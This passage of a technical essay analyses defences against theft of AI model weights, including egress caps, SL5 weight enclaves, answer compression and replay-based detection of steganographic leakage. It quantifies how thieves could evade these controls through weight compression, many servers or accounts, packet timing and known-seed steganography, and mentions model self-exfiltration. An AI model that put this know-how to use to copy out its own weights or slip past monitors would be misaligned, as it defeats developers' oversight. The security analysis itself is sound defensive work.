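4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 63 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bits per second,

or about 685 megabytes a day. That is more than 600 times the rate that the Orange Book called "high".

### A fast channel behind a slow link

Some hardware channels, such as the one of 44 megabits per second on the H100 GPU, are too fast for the size of the weights to offer much protection. But that channel would take the data only as far as the network partition. The data would still have to cross the outside link, so the theft could go no faster than the slower of the two stages:

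time ≥ size ÷ min(rate inside the host, rate of the link).

| Covert channel inside the host | Outside link | Shortest time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1 gigabit per second | About 1,270 years |
| 44 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | About 25 hours |
| 44 megabits per second | Capped at 63,000 bits per second | About 2 years |

The receiver cannot avoid the limit by storing the data in the network partition and sending it later, because every bit still has to cross the link.

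The owner therefore needs a firm limit on only one of the two stages, and the link is usually the easier one to limit. A host may contain dozens of shared caches, buses and kernel variables, and even time protection left some of their channels open. A device that counts the bits on a single cable can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

The cap works only if the attacker cannot change it. The receiver runs in the network partition, so the owner has to assume that the attacker controls that partition and could switch off any cap in its software. The owner could put the cap in a separate partition with exclusive use of the network hardware, but a kernel flaw could defeat both the isolation and the cap. A separate device on the cable would keep working even if the attacker took over the whole host. The owner would need such a device on every connection that leads out, including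 backup and maintenance connections.

An external cap on output also slows a thief who hides pieces of the weights in the model's permitted answers. A proof of the kernel's isolation does not prevent this kind of theft.

### The proposal for upload limits

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out this argument in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He observed that defenders usually have to protect small files, such as emails or source code, whereas model weights are extremely large. A developer might therefore be able to cap the data leaving its inference servers, the machines that run the model for users, at a level high enough for normal service but too low to steal the weights. The cap would hold even if an attacker fully controlled those servers. Greenblatt did not claim to have invented the idea and expected it was already well known.

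He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that such a scheme could, fairly cheaply, force thieves to defeat the data centre's physical security, for example by carrying the weights out on a thumb drive. He thought it about 60 per cent likely that a serious effort to restrict uploads and compress the model's answers would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. He was most uncertain about how much text a model would generate over its lifetime compared with its size.

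These figures are rough guesses. Greenblatt wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post, although he had discussed the general idea with several. He later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had started to favour smaller models.

In the Redwood Research design, an inner data centre holds the weights and generates the answers, while an outer one deals with users. The cap applies to the connection between them. This gives more protection than a cap on the example host's outside link, because it separates the weights from the machines exposed to the internet. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an intermediate data centre next to the inner one. Much of their data would never need to leave the site, and the developer would limit uploads from there too.

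Greenblatt wanted several independent systems to measure the traffic, each receiving its own copy of the signal through an optical splitter. Some would use hardware made by an entirely different process, in case the usual hardware contained a back door. The systems could be simple devices with no internet connection and only a display for staff to read. He also proposed cables that physically cannot carry uploads above a certain rate. The cables are the stronger safeguard because they delay the theft even if nobody notices it, whereas a monitor helps only if someone responds in time.

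He also suggested a way to disrupt slow thefts. The owner can shuffle the order of a model's neurons, along with the weights that connect them, without changing the model's answers. If the owner does this regularly, pieces of the weights copied at different times no longer fit together. The thief has to either put each piece into a standard order before sending it, which may be hard to do unnoticed, or upload much more data. At 685 megabytes a day, stealing the example host's weights would take about 730 days, so with daily shuffles almost every day's piece would be in a different order.

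### What a cap on bytes leaves out

A device that counts bytes misses any information carried by their timing. Suppose the example host sends 64-byte packets at the cap of 63,000 bits per second, which is about 123 packets a second with an average gap of 8 milliseconds. If the receiver can time each packet to the nearest microsecond, the gaps can carry up to about 14 bits each, or roughly 1,800 bits per second. This is less than 3 per cent of the cap and would shorten a two-year theft by about three weeks.

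The loophole is much larger if the cap counts only the contents of packets and not their headers, because an attacker could then send any number of empty packets. On a 1-gigabit Ethernet link, the smallest packet takes 672 nanoseconds, so the sender can choose about 1.5 million times a second whether to send one or stay silent. At one bit per choice, the attacker could send out the weights in about 31 days without using any of the cap. The owner therefore has to count everything that crosses the cable.

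Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research also mentions leaks through message timing. He thought developers could keep these leaks negligible, but that this might require the computers that operate the cable to be uncompromised. Counting bytes requires only one uncompromised monitor, but a monitor that receives a copy of the signal cannot change when the bytes leave.

A trusted device in the path of the traffic could remove the timing signal by collecting the outgoing data and releasing packets of equal size at equal intervals, filled with dummy data when it had nothing to send. Like fixed schedules for partitions, this would add some delay and leave some capacity unused.

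Data can also leave without using the link. A program can vary the radio signals its hardware emits to encode data, and a person can carry out a drive. Someone who takes ten minutes to walk out with 500 gigabytes moves data at about 6.7 gigabits per second, faster than any rate in the tables above. Greenblatt proposed a building with a single entrance, thick concrete walls and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). Staff would work in groups of five and watch one another, and guards would search everyone on the way out. He acknowledged that thieves might still get non-metallic storage devices past the searches.

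A cap also does not stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than losing the weights, though still capable of causing huge problems. He guessed that developers could make it hard for an intruder to do this without eventually being detected.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted egress controls. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic explains in its announcement of the policy's third version that a model whose capabilities passed certain thresholds was supposed to receive stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse or the theft of its weights. On 22 May 2025, the company announced that it had applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

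In its report on that decision, Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls", which limit outbound traffic, among its security improvements, along with two-party authorisation and control over the software on employees' computers. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues such documents, quotes the company making the size argument for these limits, which "can leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". Anthropic also wrote of rate limits that it expected to reach later, so the controls of May 2025 were not yet final.

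The ASL-3 measures were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers, a much easier aim than SL5. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously it had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. This matters for egress controls because some employees must be able to adjust the cap. If two-party authorisation applies to that setting, it would make it harder for one of them to raise the cap alone.

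Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all the company's models and that its security must now cover insider threats. This suggests the egress controls remain in place. However, Anthropic does not appear to have published the rate at which it caps egress, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

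The model might also copy out its own weights. Anthropic calls this "self-exfiltration" and includes it among the possible pathways to harm in its sabotage risk report of February 2026. Nobody would need to plant a sender, because the model already runs where the weights are, but it would still have to get the same amount of data across the same link.

### The SL5 standard's weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for protecting models from state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue that adds guidance and specific values to existing controls. The current version, 0.1, covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and special chips.

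The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a core team that leads about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from AI developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

The standard places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and running the model, happens inside an enclave. An enclave may run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave is part of a larger SL5 network, where researchers can run less thoroughly reviewed code in confined environments. The larger network has no external connections, so a thief who got the weights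 out of an enclave would still need a way out of that network.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The task force intends this limit to prevent theft even if the attacker has bypassed the other controls and nobody detects the attempt. Developers must also monitor the traffic, including for messages hidden in ordinary outputs.

Enclaves make fast covert channels between processors less important. On the example host, such a channel could connect the partition that holds the weights to the one with the outside link. In the SL5 design, all the machines that need the weights are on the same side of the cap, so a fast channel between them does not bring the data any closer to the outside. This design requires separate hardware and buildings.

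Developers are also not allowed to connect enclaves directly to each other. Staff have to move anything too large for the cap, such as a copy of the whole model, on encrypted physical media. These rules would make it difficult to train one model at several sites, which the task force lists as an open question. Using physical media also makes it routine to carry weights out of the building, so security depends more on the people who handle the media and on the encryption keys.

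The rate limit depends on an assumption that the task force states openly: the models must be much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. The cap cannot be lower than the legitimate traffic, so the longest delay it can guarantee is

days = size of the weights ÷ output needed per day.

If the example host's weights were in an enclave that had to release 685 megabytes a day, stealing them would take at least two years. At 5 gigabytes a day it would take 100 days, and at 50 gigabytes, 10 days. If the assumption fails, the standard requires other controls, but the guidance on the cap does not specify them. The guidance leaves it to developers to set the limit based on the size of the model and the threat. The task force lists the right thresholds as another open question.

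The standard suggests several ways to keep outputs small. If a system needs large amounts of data, developers can move it into the enclave. They can also remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or release only combined results. For research, the protected model could write a general plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave could carry it out.

The standard also covers some of the paths that a cap on bytes misses. The task force thinks an advanced model might signal by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, so the standard requires shielded buildings and, for racks that process the weights, enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. It also bans wireless devices and requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times. The guidance on the cap does not mention packet timing.

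The standard also does not require covert channel analysis. Its system and communications controls skip from SC-29, on using diverse technology, to SC-32, on partitioning, and so omit SC-31, which covers that analysis. The task force updated the standard in June 2026, but it still has 43 controls in ten families, so the update probably did not add SC-31.

The omission may reflect the focus on measures with long lead times, since developers can analyse covert channels after building the facility. But the task force plans to base the complete standard on Impact Level 6, the US Department of Defense's requirements for cloud systems that hold data classified up to Secret. SC-31 does not appear in those requirements either, according to myctrl.tools' *SC System and Communications Protection*. Unless the task force adds it, a developer could meet the complete standard without estimating the rate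 of any covert channel.

If the cap holds, this gap may matter little for the weights. It matters more inside the enclave, where the AI chips must keep sensitive data from the host computers that control them. The task force warns that a compromised host could combine individually harmless operations into a channel for extracting data. Developers must prevent this, but they do not have to estimate how much data the channel could carry.

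## How compression, parallel channels and model outputs weaken the size argument

The two-year limit on stealing the example host's weights assumes that the thief has to send all 500 gigabytes through one link capped at 685 megabytes a day. But a thief can shrink the weights first and may control many servers at once, and a popular service has to send out far more than 685 megabytes a day.

### Smaller copies of the weights

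Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. These compressed models have to work immediately, but a thief can accept a copy that barely works at first, as long as further training repairs it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a thief could therefore compress the weights.

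Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns, then does the same to the remaining errors. They applied it to Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then rebuilt the weights and trained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount its developer had used. The table compares the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent, with its accuracy under AQLM, a leading method for models that must run in compressed form.

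| Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU accuracy | Accuracy with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5% | – |
| 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4% | 24.1% |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the model lost only 1.6 percentage points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is 13.9-fold. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a precursor by Brown and Mazeika, gave the same 16-fold figure. A model with random weights scored only 25.6 per cent after the same training, so training on the billion tokens repaired knowledge that had survived the compression rather than teaching it afresh.

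MMLU may understate the damage. On ordinary web text, the loss at 1.15 bits rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The larger Qwen2-7B's score also fell more, by 5 points at 3.01 bits per parameter and 22 points at about 1.5. But Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, so the larger drop may reflect the shorter training.

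They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They found that the compressed weights were numerically close to the originals, but did not evaluate the resulting model. Small errors in the weights can still add up to a model that does not work, and the measure of closeness they used also depends on how large the original weights were. The 160-fold figure justifies testing the compressed model, but is too weakly supported to use in calculating how fast a thief could steal the weights.

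If the example host stores its weights at 16 bits per parameter, 13.9-fold compression would reduce them to 36 gigabytes and cut the time needed to steal them from 730 days to 52. Compression helps the thief less if the owner already stores the weights at 8 bits, because the same 500 gigabytes then hold twice as many parameters. Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, 500 gigabytes of 8-bit weights would take 105 days to steal, and 500 gigabytes of 4-bit weights would take 210 days. If 160-fold compression worked, the thief would need less than five days. All these times assume that the results for small models carry over to one with at least 250 billion parameters.

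Brown and colleagues tried to make a model harder to compress by training it to have less correlated weights. This made compression 3 to 10 per cent less effective, which would add two to five days to the 52 days.

### Many servers and many accounts

A popular model runs on many servers at once, and an attacker who controls several of them can take a different part of the weights from each. The time then falls to

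time = size ÷ (number of servers × rate per server).

A hundred copies of the example host, each with its own cap of 685 megabytes a day, could together leak the full 500 gigabytes in about a week. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. At the example host's rate, this would take less than two hours, probably too little time for anyone to intervene. The owner therefore has to limit the total data leaving all the servers that hold the same weights, as well as the amount leaving each one.

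Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has taken over a server but cannot simply send out a file, because the provider checks that outgoing traffic looks like ordinary answers. The thief opens many customer accounts, and the server hides pieces of the weights in the answers it sends them, for instance by choosing between equally plausible words. This is called steganography. The time in days is

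T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s).

M is the size of the weights in bits, N is the number of accounts, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The compression ratio c is a fraction, so 32-fold compression means c = 1/32.

Brown and colleagues based their estimates on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. They assumed up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users, and set s at 0.1. The formula then gives these times:

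| What each account receives per day | Bits per account per day | Time without compression | Time with c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 240,000 | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

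The paper's claim that compression cuts a theft "from months to days" applies to a service that produces images. With text alone, stealing even the compressed weights takes half a year. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about 50-fold, more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, speech and video, so that only its text has to leave the protected machines.

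The transfer times that assume compression are also optimistic for the thief. A compression ratio of 1/32 leaves half a bit per parameter, and Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points on MMLU even at 0.58 bits.

Extra accounts do not help a thief exceed a cap on the whole link. The 200,000 text accounts would together receive 6 gigabytes a day, nearly nine times what the example host may send. Extra accounts become useful when the service is so popular that its owner has to set a high cap.

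### Text that has to leave

The owner of a public service can close most other connections but has to let answers reach the customers. At ten pages per person per day, 685 megabytes a day is enough for about 23,000 people. Ten million people would need 300 gigabytes a day, and a link of that capacity could carry the example host's uncompressed weights in 40 hours. At one terabyte a day, a figure Rinberg and colleagues use in their calculations, the transfer would take 12 hours.

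The owner can reduce the traffic by compressing answers before they cross the capped link, as Greenblatt proposed along with his upload limits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how much traffic this could save. In the most effective lossless method, both sides of the link run the same small language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the predictions, so predictable text takes very few bits.

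Gzip, an ordinary compression program, reduces most text to about 33 per cent of its size. Earlier researchers had reached about 10 per cent by using language models on text similar to the models' training data. The 2026 study found that adding adapters, small sets of extra parameters that tune a model to a subject, halved the compressed size of AI-generated text compared with using the same model alone. If the service may change the wording, it can have the large model restate its answer as briefly as possible and then compress the result. On mathematics and coding problems, this reduced the text to 3 to 4 per cent of its original size without lowering the quality of the answers.

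The study's most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the protected system drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, which the large model answers. The questions need not cross the link, because the large model's side can generate the same ones by running an identical copy of the small model. With the ten answers, the small model solved some of the problems that previously only the large model could solve: 23 to 72 per cent of them on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

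Much of this improvement did not come from the large model. On one arithmetic test, the small model solved 23 per cent of such problems when the large model answered its questions and 19 per cent when it answered them itself. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it did better answering its own questions. The ten-bit method is therefore far from ready to replace ordinary answers, and its developers propose falling back on rewriting or lossless compression when it fails.

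If compression reduces the example host's answers to a tenth of their size, the owner can lower the cap to 68.5 megabytes a day without affecting customers. Stealing the uncompressed weights would then take 20 years instead of two. A thief who compressed the weights 13.9-fold would need about 525 days, so the two kinds of compression nearly cancel out.

Compressing answers and checking that they look normal offer overlapping protection. Brown and colleagues estimate that plausible text can hide about 5 bits in a 40-bit word, or roughly a tenth. Good compression also reduces text to about a tenth of its size, because it removes everything predictable and keeps only the writer's real choices. The thief hides data in those same choices, so weights disguised as normal answers could fill nearly all of a compressed link. The advantage of compression is that the lower cap holds even if nobody recognises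 the theft.

### Replaying answers to find hidden data

A provider can also check whether an answer is the one the model would have given. To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can reproduce the answer.

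Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an isolated verification server should do this for a random sample of answers. It can check every position of a finished answer in one pass, so it needs much less computing time than the original server did. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

The replay does not match perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the machine is. These tiny differences sometimes tip a close choice between two tokens. In the experiments this affected about 2 per cent of tokens. If two tokens are possible at each of those positions and only one everywhere else, a thief can hide on average

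0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token.

This simplified bound holds only if the receiver does not know the seed and the thief cannot search many possible answers for one with unusually many close choices.

The paper's main bound does not need those conditions. If the verifier would accept any of n tokens at a given position, a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide at most log₂ n bits there. Rinberg and colleagues added this up over 500 ordinary prompts and found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, could leak less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. They describe this as slowing a thief at least 200-fold. Prompts designed by an attacker might create more positions where the verifier would accept several tokens, which would allow a higher rate.

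A token can carry at most about 16 bits, but a thief could reach that rate only by sending gibberish, which much simpler filters would catch. Replaying answers limits the thief to 0.5 per cent of that maximum, or about 0.08 bits per token. A more careful thief could hide data in a tenth of the roughly 36 bits that a token of plain text takes up, and so send 3.6 bits per token. Replaying answers would slow this thief about 45-fold.

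The paper gives two different figures for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest tokens that the verifier classes as "dangerous". The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. About one in twenty honest answers of 500 tokens would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and nearly all of them would at 1 per cent.

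Replaying answers also requires a complete record of what the server sent and a verification server that the attacker does not control. The attacker must not be able to choose the seed or predict which answers the provider will check. Rinberg and colleagues exclude timing channels, so the owner would still need a separate defence against data encoded in the gaps between packets.

### A test that adds up weak evidence

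A patient thief might leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence from many answers. They look for tokens that differ from the replay at positions where the choice of token was not close, because rounding errors are unlikely to explain these differences.

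From a set of honest answers, they estimate an upper limit q on how often an answer contains such a mismatch. A running score starts at 1, and after each new answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The monitor sets λ, which controls how strongly the score reacts, using only earlier answers. If the server is honest, the score does not rise on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven versions of this test, each with a different definition of a close choice, and raise the alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. Allowing for errors in q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

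They tested four models against an attacker who did not know the seed and one who did. An attacker who knows the seed can work out which choices are close and hide data only there. For each setting they drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers and counted how many raised an alarm:

| Model | Seed unknown: bits per token | Caught | Seed known: bits per token | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 100% | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0 / 46 / 100% |
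| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 100% | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6 / 100 / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 100% | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0 / 0 / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 100% | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0 / 0 / 0% |

The test typically detected an attacker who did not know the seed within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms on honest traffic. It missed nearly all the known-seed attacks on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models produced more mismatches even when the server was honest, which made the attacks harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested only four models, so they could not tell whether the mixture-of-experts design was responsible.

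They also tested the earlier token classification, raising an alarm at the first token classified as "dangerous". This rule missed every attack without the seed and raised false alarms in at least 98 per cent of the honest sequences. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results for individual tokens. Each honest sequence contained more than 50,000 tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token would produce about five alarms per sequence.

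The small calibration set may explain some of the misses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated q from 125 honest answers per model. Even with no mismatches in those answers, their formula would have set q at about 5.6 per cent, and the test could not reliably detect an attack that caused mismatches less often than that. A provider could calibrate on many more answers, but the calibration is valid only if later prompts are similar, and attackers can choose their own prompts. If the attacker already controls the server during calibration, the theft will look like normal behaviour.

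A separation kernel could help keep the seed secret. Software that controls the whole weights partition would normally have access to the seed, but the owner of the example host could put the program that chooses tokens in its own partition. An attacker in the weights partition would then have to work without the seed, and the test detected every such attack. The owner would also need to analyse covert channels between the two partitions, because a seed can be as short as an encryption key and even a slow channel could leak it.

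### How long a thief goes unnoticed

A theft that takes months succeeds only if nobody stops it first. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability p of detection each day, so the chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is

(1 − p)^T.

They set p at 0.1 per cent, which gives an intruder an even chance of remaining hidden for 693 days. In their text-only scenario, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2 to 83 per cent. They call the value of p "highly situational", and the result depends heavily on it:

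| Time needed on the example host | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 days (full weights) | 48% | 0.07% | Almost 0 |
| 52 days (compressed weights) | 95% | 59% | 7% |
| 7 days (full weights, 100 hosts) | 99% | 93% | 70% |

When p is 0.1 per cent, the two-year limit alone stops only about half of all attempts. It protects an owner much better if they also have a 1 per cent chance of noticing the intruder each day.

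The value of 0.1 per cent may be too low for an attack that uses 200,000 accounts. If discovering any one of them exposed the theft, each account's risk of discovery would have to be no more than one in 200 million per day. But a provider might close some accounts as ordinary spam without realising what they were for.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the extra risk of working faster. Suppose instead that the daily risk is proportional to the amount sent, so that p = k × r, where r is the number of bits sent per day. A theft of S bits takes S ÷ r days, and if p is small the chance of success is approximately

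e^(−p × T) = e^(−k × S).

The speed cancels out, so the thief gains nothing by sending data faster or slower, but still gains by sending less. A thief with a 1 per cent chance of stealing the uncompressed weights unnoticed would have a 72 per cent chance after compressing them 13.9-fold. Compression therefore helps the thief even if the provider is good at noticing unusual amounts of traffic.

Brown and colleagues examined a variant of Greenblatt's shuffling defence that regularly rotates the weights in a model's attention layers. They found that a thief could undo part of the rotation mathematically. With a few dozen training steps, they recovered useful weights from one layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

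They also tested a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It cannot prevent a theft, but it could help investigators trace one. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, which is a mild test because the thief in their compression experiment trained on a billion. They did not test attempts to remove the watermark.

### The example host with every change

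Taken one at a time, the changes affect the example host's two-year limit as follows:

| Change | Shortest time to steal the weights |
|---|---|
| None | 2 years |
| Thief compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter | 52 days |
| Thief controls 100 hosts with separate caps | 7 days |
| Thief controls 1,460 hosts, which together send 1 terabyte a day | 12 hours |
| Owner compresses answers to a tenth and lowers the cap | 20 years |
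| Owner replays answers and limits leaks to 0.08 bits per token | 900 years |

A small service that replays its answers is well protected, because it produces too little text to hide the weights in. The 1,460 hosts in the table could serve about 33 million people at ten pages a day each. If a thief controls all of them and compresses the weights to 36 gigabytes, the times are much shorter:

| Owner's defence | Shortest time to steal the weights |
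|---|---|
| Caps only | 52 minutes |
| Answers compressed to a tenth, caps lowered to match | 9 hours |
| Replay, with leaks limited to 0.08 bits per token | 16 days |
| Replay and sequential test, with the thief at 0.03 bits per token | 43 days |

The last row uses the fastest attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the sequential test of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues never detected within 250 answers. The test might miss faster attacks on other models or detect this one after more answers, so this speed is not a guaranteed limit. If the provider has a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering the intrusion in some other way, the thief would finish about 65 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent a day, this falls to about 11 per cent.

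## Keys and credentials as small secrets

A thief who can hide 0.03 bits in each output token needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens to send the example host's 500 gigabytes of weights, but only about 8,500 to send its 256-bit storage key. A covert channel would leak the key in about four minutes at 1 bit per second, or 43 minutes at 0.1 bits per second.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the slow attacks their test missed can still steal small secrets. Even the attacks that it caught within a few answers may have been fast enough to leak a key. Their mismatch figures imply that honest answers averaged between about 210 and 450 tokens, depending on the model. If the attacker's answers were equally long, an attacker without the seed would have sent this much by the time of a typical alarm:

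| Model | Answers before the alarm (median) | Bits per token | Bits leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.105 | About 130 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.159 | About 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.183 | About 740 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.120 | About 470 |

On three of the four models, the alarm would have come after the whole key had leaked. In the example host, the thief would first have to move the key from the key partition to the program that writes the answers, which could require another covert channel.

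### The key and the encrypted file

The storage key is useless without the encrypted copy of the weights. That copy is as large as the weights, and the thief can't compress it because it looks like random data. Sending it over the outside link at the cap would take two years, compared with 52 days for decrypted and compressed weights. The key becomes useful when the encrypted copy leaves by a route that the cap does not cover.

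Owners create such routes themselves when they send backups to storage companies, return failed disks to the manufacturer or move copies between sites. RAND advises developers to encrypt weights both in storage and in transit, and the SL5 Task Force requires encrypted physical media for large transfers between weight enclaves. Encryption makes these practices much safer, but it may lead people to handle the encrypted copies less carefully. Once a courier or storage technician has copied a 500-gigabyte encrypted disk, only the 256-bit key still has to be sent out under the cap.

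The thief doesn't need to steal the encrypted weights and the key at the same time. A disk copied today is useful if the key leaks a year from now, as long as the model is still worth having. The owner therefore has to track every encrypted copy and physically destroy old disks.

A breach at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, followed this pattern in 2022, although the reports describe no covert channel. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Fines LastPass £1.2m After 2022 Breach*, a hacker first broke into an employee's laptop and stole encrypted credentials for a backup database. LastPass believed the keys were safe because it kept them elsewhere. The hacker then attacked the computer of a senior employee who had access to them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), found that this employee's password vault contained a decryption key and an access key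 for Amazon's cloud service. Together with material stolen earlier, these let the hacker extract the contents of the database.

The theft compromised the personal information of up to 1.6 million British users, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) set the fine at £1,228,283. Storing the key separately delayed the hacker but did not prevent the theft.

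The hacker also obtained encrypted customer data, but the ICO found no evidence that anyone had decrypted the customers' passwords. The master password that opens each vault stays on the customer's device, so breaking into the company did not reveal it. A thief who holds an encrypted vault can still try to guess a weak master password, and keep guessing for as long as the contents are valuable.

### Signing keys and login credentials

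Unlike the decryption key, the Amazon access key in the LastPass case was a login credential. It gave the hacker a fast, ordinary way to fetch the encrypted data. If the owner keeps a backup on a service that accepts logins from outside, a thief who leaks both kinds of secret from the example host might not need to copy a disk.

Credentials are often smaller than storage keys. A password of 12 random characters from a standard keyboard contains about 79 bits, so a channel of 1 bit per second would leak it in about 79 seconds. But the thief has to find a login page that accepts the credential, and using it may leave a record. The owner can also cancel it. If the system requires two people to approve an action, one person's credential is not enough.

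A signing key lets its holder approve software. Under the SL5 standard, the AI chips in a weight enclave accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host computer. The SL5 Task Force considers this essential because firmware implements the chip's other protections. Someone with the manufacturer's signing key could sign firmware that switches off memory isolation and encryption, although they would still need a way to deliver it to the chip.

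A common type of signing key has 256 bits, so it takes as long to leak as the storage key. An RSA key of 3,072 bits takes longer, but the thief needs only one of its two prime factors, which has 1,536 bits and would take about 26 minutes at 1 bit per second. The thief can use a signing key without also stealing an encrypted file. Replacing a stolen signing key can be very difficult, because the chips check signatures against keys that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The example host's kernel can't protect a signing key that the chip manufacturer holds, so the manufacturer would need comparable security.

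### Why capacity can miss a short message

Evaluators normally judge a covert channel by its capacity, which is an average over a very long transmission. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that this average can be misleading when the secret is short. They described a noiseless channel that takes one tick of the clock to send the first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes

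1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

The average rate, n ÷ (2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. But it can still send any four-bit message in 15 ticks without error.

With millisecond ticks, this channel could send only 34 bits in the first year, so it would not threaten the example host's key. Moskowitz and Kang's other example is more worrying. A channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but after the first tick only 28 bits of a 128-bit key remain unknown. That leaves about 270 million possible keys, which an ordinary computer could test in seconds against a copy of the encrypted file. A 256-bit key would still have 156 unknown bits, far too many to guess.

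Real channels may behave similarly if they open only during certain events. Suppose the example host restarts once a month, and for three seconds after each restart a channel carries 100 bits per second. Its average rate is about 0.0001 bits per second, a thousandth of the rate at which the Orange Book advises auditing, but it would leak the entire storage key at the first restart.

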